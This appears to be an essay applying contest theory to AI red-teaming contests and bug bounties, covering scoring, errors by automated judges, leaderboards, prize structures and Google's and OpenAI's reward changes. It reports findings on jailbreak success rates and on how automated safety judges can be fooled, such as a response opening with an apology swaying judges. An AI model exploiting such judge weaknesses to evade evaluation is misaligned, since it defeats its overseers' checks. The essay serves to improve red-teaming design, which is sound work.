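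The formula stops working when there is too little noise. In the example, once s falls below about 0.28, an entrant would do better to give up almost entirely than to match her rival's effort. Lazear and Rosen note that an equilibrium with predictable effort exists only when chance plays a significant part. With less noise, entrants randomise their effort, as equally matched entrants do in the models without luck.

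An organiser can reduce noise by testing each entry more than once, because the same attack may work on one run and fail on the next. Running each entry four times and averaging the results halves the standard deviation of this kind of luck. By the formula, that raises effort as much as doubling the prize gap, and it is probably much cheaper.

### Errors by automated judges

Repeated runs do not correct an evaluator that makes the same mistake every time. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that their automated evaluator agreed with human labels in 89.0% of cases. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and 23.6% of successful attacks as failures.

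Errors like these weaken incentives. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a failed attack with probability a and wrongly fails a successful one with probability b. If an entrant raises her true chance of success by one percentage point, her chance of a pass rises by 1 − a − b points. At the error rates Timm and colleagues measured, the rise is 0.74 points, so a bounty for each pass gives about three quarters of the incentive it would give with a perfect judge.

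The same errors matter more when successful attacks are rare. If 30 of 1,000 submitted attacks really work, a judge with these error rates would pass about 23 of them, along with about 22 that do not work, so almost half the passes would be mistakes. If errors were independent, someone who submitted 100 failed attacks would have a 90% chance of getting at least one undeserved pass.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. It tested four specialised judges on 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model, the type of attack and the subject of the request. Attacks that relied on generating many responses gained the most from false passes, because each new response gave the judge another chance to make a mistake.

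That test was unusually hard because the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many obvious refusals. The models were also fairly small, and newer judges may do better. But a contest depends heavily on such difficult cases, since entrants choose which responses to submit and may learn what the judge tends to accept. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, which found that starting a response with an apology could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%.

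Gray Swan allows appeals to human experts, but appeals correct only some of these errors. Entrants have reason to appeal when their attack wrongly fails, but not to report it when it wrongly passes. Human reviewers should therefore check the passes that decide the main prizes even when nobody complains.

A majority vote among several judges can also be more accurate than a single judge. If three judges made independent errors at the rates Timm and colleagues report, a majority vote would pass 86% of successful attacks, compared with 76% for one judge, and would pass fewer than 0.2% of failed ones. Judges built on similar models probably share many errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

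### What common scoring rules reward

When a leaderboard counts successes, entrants can often score most by repeating an attack that already works rather than looking for a stronger one, even if every entry is judged correctly. Suppose an entrant has one weekend left. She could adapt a known attack to get 20 more successes against weak models, or look for an attack on the most resistant model with a one-in-four chance of finding it. If every success earns one point, the search earns an expected quarter of a point, unless the new attack would also work on many targets she has not yet broken.

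Counting also fails to separate entrants once several reach the maximum, as probably happened at the top of Gray Swan's 2025 leaderboard. A stronger attack then adds nothing to their scores. Breaking the tie by speed rewards people who could start early or who chose easy targets first. It also encourages entrants to submit the first version that passes instead of spending another day on a better one. Anyone who reaches the maximum later cannot overtake those already there, even with better attacks.

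All-or-nothing tests come closer to measuring strength, because they require one attack to work on every question. They strongly reward reliability. An attack with an independent 80% chance of succeeding on each of five questions passes the test 33% of the time. Raising the chance per question to 95% raises the chance of passing to 77%. With ten questions, the same improvement raises the chance of passing from 11% to 60%.

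This advantage disappears if entrants can retry as often as they like. An attack that works on each question only half the time passes a five-question test about 3% of the time. In 100 independent tries, it has a 96% chance of passing at least once, so passing depends mostly on how many times an entrant tries. An organiser could fix this by letting entrants practise freely and then running the final version of each attack a set number of times.

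All-or-nothing tests also discard most of the information they produce, since they count a near miss as a failure and a narrow pass as a full success.

### Measuring the strength of an attack

A better score must start with a definition of strength. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five risk areas, and they count how many areas it covers. In July 2026 they found such jailbreaks for two of the four flagship models they tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

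The effort needed to find an attack is a measure of how weak the defence is. It is useful to a developer, but a contest should not give more points to attacks that took longer to find. The table lists some measures an organiser could use to rank entries.

| Measure | How to test it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of repeated runs that succeed | Close entries need many runs |
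| Transfer | Number of other models the attack defeats, with more credit for resistant ones | The result depends on which models the organiser picks |
| Breadth | Number of tasks or risk areas in which it works | Areas may overlap |
| Severity | Expert rating of the harm that the response or action could cause | Expert time is expensive |

Suppose one attack has a true success rate of 85% and another 75%. If the organiser runs each 20 times, the weaker one will score higher about one time in five. With 100 runs each, that falls to about one time in 25. These rough calculations assume independent runs. Testing every submission 100 times would be expensive, so an organiser could use a few runs to identify the leading entries and then test only those thoroughly.

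Scoring severity is harder to automate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels for whether a model had complied with a request, and a response counted as harmful even if its information was wrong. An attack can therefore score highly while producing something useless. Specialists would have to check the content. A rank-order contest needs only comparisons, and specialists may find it easier to decide which of two responses is more harmful than to give each a consistent mark out of ten.

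These measures can rank the same attacks differently. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on one model ranks above an attack that succeeds 40% of the time on eight models if reliability counts most, but below it if transfer counts most. A developer protecting one product may care more about reliability, while a government institute that tests many companies' models may care more about transfer. The organiser should decide which measure counts most and publish that decision before the contest, so that entrants know what to aim for.

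### How instructions change what people find

Entrants also respond to how the organiser describes the task. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied in 13 ways, including their length, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they gave examples. Scoring ranged from a yes or no to a numerical score that the attacker could use to improve the next attempt.

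The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises, including ones run by Anthropic, Gray Swan and UK AISI, and rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 sets to the same AI attacker and scored 20,812 of its attacks on five models. The table shows the average success rates.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
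| Risk named broadly, fairly precisely or very precisely | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of a successful attack almost as much as the model under attack did. Changing the harm typically shifted those odds by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. An organiser who compares success rates from two contests with different instructions could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in safety.

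The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on how the risk is described. Some of the five original texts had examples and others did not, so the difference in success rates may come from something else about those texts. Feffer and colleagues also tested an AI attacker rather than people, and did not vary incentives. Human entrants with a prize to win may pay more attention to the scoring rules than to the examples. Average success rates are also a poor guide to the strongest attack, because examples could raise the average by encouraging imitation while making original attacks rarer.

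### When a pass mark helps

A pass mark can push entrants to do more than they otherwise would, but it can also make them give up. The standard model with one prize of 1, linear costs and evenly spread abilities shows both effects. Suppose an entry must reach a quality of r to win. An entrant of ability x can just reach it at a cost of r/x. If only abler people also pass, she wins with probability xⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of entrants. It is worth her while only if

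xⁿ ≥ r.

Anyone below that level submits nothing. Everyone above it submits

((n − 1)xⁿ + r)/n,

which is r/n more than in a contest without a pass mark. The probability that nobody finds it worth trying turns out to be exactly r.

With two entrants, the best pass mark is one third, and it raises the expected best entry from 0.25 to 0.33. With ten entrants, the best pass mark is only 0.09, and it raises the expected best entry by just 1%, because competition already makes the strongest entrants work hard. A pass mark of 0.5 lowers it from 0.45 to 0.36. (These results and the table below are calculations from the model.)

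A high pass mark can also change the best way to divide the prize money. In *Allocation of Prizes in Contests with Participation Constraints*, Megidish and Sela (2013) found that when the pass mark is high, a single prize may no longer maximise total effort or the highest effort. Splitting the prize equally among everyone who reaches the pass mark can be better. The table compares the two rules for ten entrants.

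| Pass mark | Chance that somebody passes, single prize | Best entry, single prize | Chance that somebody passes, equal shares | Best entry, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 91% | 0.45 | Almost 100% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.36 | 76% | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.09 | 18% | 0.16 |

Under equal shares, nobody has a reason to do better than the pass mark, so a low pass mark produces weak entries. When the pass mark is high, the main problem is that people don't try at all. Equal shares help with this because an entrant can win something even if a stronger rival also passes. In this example, equal shares produce the better top entry once the pass mark is above about 0.48.

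A larger prize also brings people back. If the prize is v, the chance that nobody tries falls to r/v, so doubling the prize halves that chance. In *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014) proved a related result for other distributions of ability. In their model, a larger prize makes people more likely to take part only if entries must meet a minimum quality. By doubling its bounty for a universal jailbreak, OpenAI could therefore have encouraged people who had thought the test too hard, although that bounty goes to the first valid attack, not the best one.

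A high pass mark looks better if the organiser cares about how much it expects to pay rather than how much it offers. With ten entrants, a pass mark of 0.5 and a prize of 1.5, somebody passes two thirds of the time, so the expected payment is 1. The expected best entry is 0.63, compared with 0.45 for a prize of 1 that the organiser always pays. This may be a good argument for the large, rarely paid bounties that AI developers offer. However, a third of such contests would produce nothing, and the organiser would not know whether the model was safe or nobody had thought the attempt worthwhile.

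### Live leaderboards

A live leaderboard can discourage people who see that they are far behind, or show a complacent leader that she needs to do more. Theory allows for either result, so the evidence has to come from real contests.

*Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 prediction contests on Kaggle, with prizes averaging about $30,000 and an average of 894 teams. Every contest had a live leaderboard, so the researchers fitted a model of how teams decide whether to submit again and used it to simulate the same contests without a leaderboard. In the simulations, hiding the leaderboard reduced the number of submissions by about 21% and the top score by 1.7%. Most of the lost submissions came from stronger teams. But in about a fifth of the contests, the model predicted a better top score without the leaderboard.

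They also ran an experiment in which they divided 220 students at random into 44 contests, with five invited to each, and showed a leaderboard in half of them. The contests lasted ten days, and the best predictions won a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard received an average of about 39 submissions, compared with eight in the others. Their average top score was also higher, at 0.22 compared with 0.16.

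The experiment is good evidence that leaderboards can increase effort, because leaderboards were randomly assigned to contests. However, the contests were tiny, the prize was small and the task was a simple exercise. In the larger Kaggle contests, the estimated effect on the top score was much smaller.

An experiment on the Chinese crowdsourcing site Taskcn found the opposite effect. Liu, Yang and colleagues posted 120 translation tasks there in 2009, each with a single prize of 100 or 300 yuan. In 80 of them, the researchers posed as an ordinary user and submitted an excellent translation early, which other users could read before deciding whether to compete.

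After adjusting for task difficulty and date, the researchers found that the early translation reduced the number of serious submissions by 1.3 per task, from an average of around five. The best later submission also scored 0.53 points lower on a seven-point scale. Better translators were more likely to stay away. The total number of submissions hardly changed, because most were machine translations that took almost no effort, and their senders did not seem to care who was ahead.

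The two results are compatible because a Kaggle team can see a rival's score without seeing how the rival achieved it, and can keep improving its own work, while people on Taskcn saw a finished translation that would be hard to beat. Lemus and Marshall also found that leaderboards helped more when each submission was costly compared with the prize, and when strong players' scores varied a lot, because the lead then changed hands more often.

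Red-teaming is probably more like Kaggle when people find attacks by search and the score has no ceiling. A live leaderboard should then help, as long as it shows scores and keeps the attacks private. If the score has a maximum and someone reaches it in the first week, a leaderboard could do harm, since everyone else would see that they could not overtake the leader.

To stop entrants from tailoring their work to the leaderboard, Kaggle calculates public scores from one part of the test data and the final ranking from another part that entrants never see results for. A red-teaming organiser could similarly hold back some models or target behaviours for the final scoring. An attack that only exploited a quirk of the public judge would then be less likely to win.

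Organisers can also change the rewards as a contest unfolds. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) reports that making prizes depend on what has happened so far can significantly improve results. Gray Swan offered a prize of this kind, a speed prize that grew until someone qualified for it.

### When to hide successes

Telling entrants that nobody has succeeded can also discourage them, because it suggests that the task may be impossible. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) studies contests in which nobody knows at the start whether success is possible, and the organiser wants to maximise the chance of at least one success. Whether a universal jailbreak is possible is often unknown at the start too.

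The simplest model has two entrants and two rounds. In a public contest, the organiser announces any success after each round and gives the whole prize to the first person to succeed. In a hidden contest, the organiser announces nothing until the end and divides the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded by then.

Suppose the prize is $10,000 and each round of work costs an entrant $900. There is a 50% chance that a working attack exists, and if it does, each entrant who works has a 60% chance of finding it in each round. (These numbers are invented for illustration, and the results come from putting them into the paper's formulas.)

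In the public contest, both entrants work in the first round. If neither succeeds, both learn this, and the probability that an attack exists falls to about 14%. Another round is then worth $579 to each if both continue, and $828 to one who continues alone. Neither amount covers the $900 cost, so both stop. The chance that somebody finds the attack is 42%.

In the hidden contest, an entrant who fails in the first round doesn't know whether her rival succeeded. If the rival did, the attack exists and she could still earn half the prize by finding it too. Given both possibilities, another round is worth $994 to her, so she continues, which raises the chance of discovery to 49%.

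The organiser has to both hide successes and share the prize. If the organiser hid successes but still gave the whole prize to the first person to succeed, another round would be worth only about $480, because the prize might already be gone. Sharing the prize in a public contest would not help either, because after a round in which both entrants failed, they would be just as pessimistic as before. If everyone knows that success is possible, the public contest with a single winner is always best in this model.

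In *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues (2021) study contests that are scored yes or no and in which success is certainly possible. They look for the design that produces the most total effort. In the best design, entrants learn immediately of their own successes but hear about their rivals only at fixed intervals. If anyone has succeeded by the end of an interval, the contest ends and all who succeeded share the prize equally. Otherwise the organiser announces that nobody has succeeded, and the contest starts again.

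The length of the interval depends on how many people compete and how much work a success takes. With 20 entrants and an expected cost per success of a tenth of the prize, the formula gives an interval just long enough to give each entrant an even chance of succeeding. If the interval were longer, entrants would expect too many winners and too small a share of the prize.

*Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) considers entrants who become less likely to succeed the longer they work, as a red-teamer might when she runs out of ideas. The best design for such entrants has an early phase in which they receive no feedback, even about their own successes, and a later phase in which they learn of a success immediately. Early successes earn a larger expected share of the prize.

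All these designs treat every success as equally good, so they suit a search for any working attack better than a search for the strongest one. Even in a search for any working attack, the hidden and shared designs have an advantage only when entrants doubt that one exists. Entrants have no such doubt in the 2021 model, and there, giving the whole prize to the first person to succeed works just as well if the organiser needs only one success.

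## How rewards and entry rules affect who takes part

The shortlist model starts with a fixed number of registered participants, but a real organiser has to attract them first. Someone capable of finding the strongest attack may decide that the prize isn't worth a month of evenings, or may find an attack and never report it.

### Whether a shortlist puts people off

A small shortlist looks like a deterrent, because most registrants can expect a rejection. In the standard model, however, it doesn't reduce anyone's expected gain from registering, as long as there is a single prize and the organiser publishes the cut-off score. (This follows from the equilibrium conditions and does not appear in the papers.)

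The expected gain of someone with ability x, before she knows whether she will get in, is u(x). In equilibrium, x × u(x) rises with ability at a rate equal to her chance of winning. That chance is F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ with or without the shortlist, because the most able registrant wins either way. Someone with no ability gains nothing in either contest, so u(x) is the same in both.

In an open contest with ten people and a prize of 1, a registrant of ability 0.9 wins 39% of the time and always spends 0.35 on effort, so her expected gain is about 0.04. If the organiser shortlists two finalists, she gets in 77% of the time and spends nothing otherwise. As a finalist she wins half the time and spends 0.45 on average, so her expected gain before selection is still about 0.04. Because the expected gain u(x) is the same in both contests at every ability x, the shortlist also leaves the financial reward for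 training unchanged.

Keeping the cut-off score secret lowers the return. With three registrants and two finalists, a registrant of the highest possible ability expects to keep 33% of the prize if the score is public and 23% if it is secret.

Applying may also take time. Suppose that open entry is free, but each applicant for a two-person shortlist must spend 5% of the prize on tests and paperwork. Of ten potential applicants, only those with ability above about 0.72 would apply, which is fewer than three on average. The expected best entry would be 0.48, down from 0.55 when applying is free but still above the 0.45 of the open contest. If applying took 10% of the prize, it would fall to 0.41. Most of the loss comes from contests with one applicant or none, since a lone finalist has no reason to work. (These figures assume that finalists learn how many people applied.)

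For a $25,000 prize, 5% is $1,250. A short form takes much less than that, but a long qualifying test might not.

Non-financial motives are probably a bigger worry, because someone who isn't admitted also misses out on the enjoyment, practice or reputation she might have wanted.

### When several prizes improve the best entry

A contest with a single prize can attract no entrants if entering takes a lot of effort. In *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, Ghosh and Kleinberg study people who decide only whether to enter, and who know the quality of what they would submit but cannot change it. This describes a red-teamer who already has an attack and is deciding whether to write it up, or one who always does her best once she starts. The paper cites a field experiment on the website Google Answers in which larger rewards attracted more answers but not better ones.

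If entering costs everyone the same amount, those above a certain quality enter and the rest stay out. The best design gives equal prizes to a certain number of top finishers. A single prize is best only when the budget is small compared with the cost of entering. With many potential entrants, the budget can be at most about 2.7 times that cost.

Suppose the budget is ten times the cost of entering and there are many potential entrants. The paper's formulas then give these results:

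- A single prize attracts 2.3 entrants on average, and nobody enters 10% of the time.
- Eight equal prizes, the best number, attract 5.6 on average, and nobody enters 0.4% of the time.

With eight prizes and fewer than six entrants, nearly everyone who enters wins something, so the prizes work much like a payment for entering.

Extra prizes improve the best entry by less than one would expect from the increase in entrants. With a single prize, the strongest person enters whenever anyone does, so extra prizes improve the best entry only in the 10% of contests that would otherwise have had no entries. The entries that the extra prizes bring in are also from weaker people.

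Dividing the money can also keep out the strongest attacker. With eight equal prizes, anyone for whom entering costs more than an eighth of the budget will stay out, however good her attack is. This may exclude experts with well-paid jobs. A single prize still produces a top entry at least a third as good as the best possible. The proof splits entrants by whether entering costs them more than half the budget. A single prize does at least as well as the best contest for the high-cost group, and at least half as well for the low-cost group.

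Stouras, Hutchison-Krupat and Chao (2022), in *The Role of Participation in Innovation Contests*, also recommend offering several prizes to guard against too few entries. In their model, the organiser knows how many people might enter but not how able each one is. Demanding too much of entrants may cause the contest to fail, while demanding too little draws in too many people, who each work less. They also consider minimum standards and a larger pool of potential entrants as ways to manage this risk.

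Other models, including the one in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, still favour one prize when entry is voluntary. Gersbach and colleagues find that a single prize attracts the most searchers in the Crowdsearch model. Searchers don't know in advance whether they will succeed, so their decision to enter depends on the average payout, and with several prizes some of the money may go unclaimed. *Markets for Ideas* (Kireyev, 2019) uses data from a platform for advertising ideas because contest theory gives ambiguous predictions about prize structure.

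For an organiser who wants the strongest attack, offering several prizes makes sense mainly when there is a real risk that no skilled attackers will enter. A public challenge that attracts hundreds of people doesn't have this problem, but a specialised one might.

### How bounties differ from contests

A bounty goes to the first valid report of a flaw, so several people can earn bounties by finding different flaws, and one person can earn more than one.

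When only the first person to report a finding is rewarded, red-teamers have less reason to spend time improving it. As an invented example, suppose a red-teamer has an attack that would earn $5,000 today, and each week there is a 5% chance that someone else reports it. If she spends four more weeks improving it, she has an 81% chance of still being first, so the improved version must earn about $6,140 to justify the wait, before counting her extra work. In a contest with a closing date, she could improve the attack until the last day without this risk.

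Most programmes also have no closing date, and interest fades over time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* estimated that the chance of finding a flaw falls in proportion to 1/t⁰·⁴, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, the chance after 16 weeks is a third of what it was after one week. A new AI model may raise the chance again, since it has new weaknesses.

The organiser of a bug bounty has more discretion than the organiser of a rank-order contest. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google publishes a maximum reward for each kind of flaw. Reviewers then decide the actual payment, with bonuses and penalties for factors such as the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. Google closes a report as a duplicate if someone has already reported the flaw, and it can also close one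 if its own staff had already found the flaw. A bug hunter cannot check for either before she starts work. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that a finding will be a duplicate, a $10,000 reward has an expected value of $7,000.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Wang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how bug hunters respond to money. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward in its main vulnerability programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards had changed little since 2013. They rose most for flaws in the most sensitive systems, which Google calls Tier 0, and stayed roughly the same for flaws in the least important systems.

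The study covers the 18 months before the change and the six months after it, from January 2023 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and anything linked to special grants or events left 957 flaws reported by 487 people. The comparison group was two Google programmes whose posted rewards did not change, with 367 flaws reported by 199 people.

| Type of flaw | Found per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after |
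|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, 48.3 | $1,507, $4,175 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9, 15.3 | $2,292, $7,558 |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5, 4.7 | $5,064, $13,017 |

The total rose by 37%, compared with 11% in the other two programmes. Tier 0 flaws increased by three a month. Judging by the paper's percentages, Google had been receiving about one every three months.

Economists measure this kind of response by elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws found divided by the percentage change in payment. Elasticity was only 0.21 for all flaws, so a 10% rise in payment went with about 2% more flaws found. It was 1.34 for high-merit reports and 7.24 for Tier 0, but both estimates are very uncertain because the numbers are small. The plausible range for Tier 0 is 2.2 to 32.

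Multiplying the averages shows that Google's monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw. That is expensive for ordinary flaws but could be a bargain for the most serious ones.

#### Newcomers and established bug hunters

After the Google programme raised its pay, the number of new people joining each month hardly changed, but a small group of newcomers was much more productive in its first six months than earlier newcomers had been. None of the most productive had moved from another Google programme. They may have come from other companies' programmes, or worked harder because the pay was better.

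People who had taken part before the increase also found more Tier 0 and high-merit flaws. The share of findings in the middling Tier 2 category fell by about half, which suggests that some people moved to better-paid targets. Wang and colleagues think bug hunters are either professionals, who look for better-paid work, or incidental finders, who report problems they come across and don't respond much to higher pay.

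#### How strong the evidence is

Only one programme received the reward increase, so the study cannot rule out other causes. The researchers tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found one in Tier 0 flaws, but no clear jump in the total. Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products that October. Without cloud flaws, the increase in the total disappears, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remain. Google's published table also described its top category differently after July, so part of the Tier 0 increase could come from relabelling.

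The effect may not have lasted. Tier 0 and high-merit findings tapered off later in 2025, perhaps because people had already found the easier ones. By then, AI tools and higher rewards elsewhere had also changed the market.

For red-teaming, the results suggest that a higher reward for the most serious attacks can attract a few very capable people without attracting a larger crowd. They don't show whether one large prize works better than several smaller ones, because Google paid for every valid flaw.

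### Private and public programmes

A public programme reaches more people but also brings in more bad reports. A 2017 paper found that fewer than a quarter of submissions on major bounty platforms were valid, and AI tools have since made weak reports easier to write. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub responded by running both a public and a private programme.

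*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) compares private programmes, which invite a fixed number of people, with public ones, which are open to an unlimited crowd. It uses a version of the Crowdsearch model, where people decide only whether to search.

One proposal is for the organiser to plant a flaw and pay for finding it, as well as for finding real ones. The planted flaw has no value in itself, but it gives people a better chance of being paid, so more of them search and some find real flaws. One planted flaw is enough, because the organiser does best to put all the money for planted flaws on the one that is easiest to find.

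In one of the paper's examples, the organiser invites two people and has a budget of 0.5. A real flaw exists with probability one half, and anyone who searches has a one-in-two chance of finding it. With the whole budget on the real flaw, each person searches 12% of the time. If the organiser instead offers about 0.34 for the real flaw and 0.16 for an easy planted one, each searches 22% of the time. (The two rewards come from the model's equilibrium condition, which the ones printed in the paper do not satisfy.)

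The table uses the paper's example of a public programme, in which searching costs each person between 1 and 2, the budget is 5 and finding the flaw is worth 10 to the organiser. It adds two private programmes for comparison. (The figures are calculations from the model.)

| Programme | Average number who search, no planted flaw | Chance of finding a real flaw that exists, no planted flaw | The same chance with a planted flaw |
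|---|---|---|---|
| Two people invited | 0.4 | 18% | 41% |
| Ten people invited | 0.7 | 30% | 52% |
| Public | 0.9 | 37% | 60% |

The public programme does best, but fewer than one person searches on average, even with an unlimited crowd. Planting a flaw in a private programme for two people helps slightly more than opening the programme to everyone. Planting a flaw would not help organisers whose budget could already attract as many searchers as they wanted.

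The comparison leaves out the effort of reading bad reports. It also assumes that the organiser invites people at random. A private programme would look better if the organiser could choose people who search well with little effort.

A planted flaw can also help a developer interpret an unclaimed bounty for a universal jailbreak, a use that may matter more in red-teaming. If a serious attacker would almost certainly find the flaw and nobody reports it, probably very few people made a serious attempt. The organiser could also start by reading reports from people who found the flaw, since they have shown some skill.

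Entrants would need proof that the planted flaw existed. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the organiser publish an encrypted description before the programme starts and reveal it afterwards, or ask a notary to confirm it. With an AI model, the organiser should probably plant the weakness in a separate test copy so it doesn't endanger ordinary users.

### Selling, publishing or withholding a finding

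Someone who finds a flaw doesn't have to report it. Exploit brokers, who buy and resell software flaws, tend to offer far more than companies do. Wang and colleagues put the difference at orders of magnitude, but add that brokers want only a narrow range of flaws. It is less clear how much anyone would pay for a jailbreak, because the developer may block it soon after someone starts using it.

Publishing can also be worth a lot, especially to academics and people looking for work, so a reward that requires confidentiality has to make up for the lost publication. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a red-teamer values publication at $10,000 and a bounty that requires silence pays $25,000. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that someone else has already claimed the bounty, reporting is worth $15,000 to her and she reports. If she thinks the chance is 70%, reporting is worth only $7,500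 and she would rather publish. An organiser could make reporting more attractive by allowing publication after a delay, as Gray Swan did in its 2025 agent challenge.

A red-teamer may also hold an attack back in the hope of a larger reward. When OpenAI doubled its bio bounty in July 2026, GPT-5.5 remained eligible for a time at the higher rate, so anyone who had saved a qualifying attack could have earned twice as much. Waiting for a reward to double increases the expected reward if the chance of still being first is above one half. Organisers who raise rewards repeatedly may teach people to wait.

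### OpenAI's higher security bounties

OpenAI's general bounty programme opened in 2023 with a top reward of $20,000 and excluded jailbreaks. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." OpenAI later raised the top reward to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

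In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate public programme for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security flaws. Its top reward is much lower, at $7,500 according to Quinn. People who can do both kinds of work therefore have a strong financial reason to look for security flaws instead.

OpenAI mentioned further changes to its bounties on 2 November 2026, when it announced an internal security exercise with the firm Cathedral. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The highest base reward stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000.

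Google had raised its top reward most, whereas OpenAI kept its top base reward the same and raised the ranges below it. If OpenAI's bug hunters responded as Google's did overall, a fourfold increase in rewards would bring in about 60% more findings. This estimate is very rough because it applies Google's result to a larger increase at another company and ignores two years of progress in AI tools. Google's results also suggest that people respond more when rewards rise most for the best findings, so the bonuses for high-quality reports may help. They multiply the base reward, which gives people some reason to keep working on a finding instead of submitting the first version.

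OpenAI also added a five-tier loyalty scheme with larger bonuses at higher tiers. This rewards returning participants and gives them less reason to take their next finding elsewhere. However, a newcomer with one exceptional finding would earn less for it than a regular participant would. In Google's programme, a few productive newcomers had been an important part of the improvement. Separate bonus pools for newly launched features may attract people when there is most to find.

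The new ranges also apply to reports that were awaiting a decision, and OpenAI will pay the difference on bounties it awarded in the previous 30 days. If bug hunters expect the same treatment next time, they have less reason to hold back a finding when they suspect rewards are about to rise. The back payment covers only a month, so it does little for someone who expects an increase later than that.
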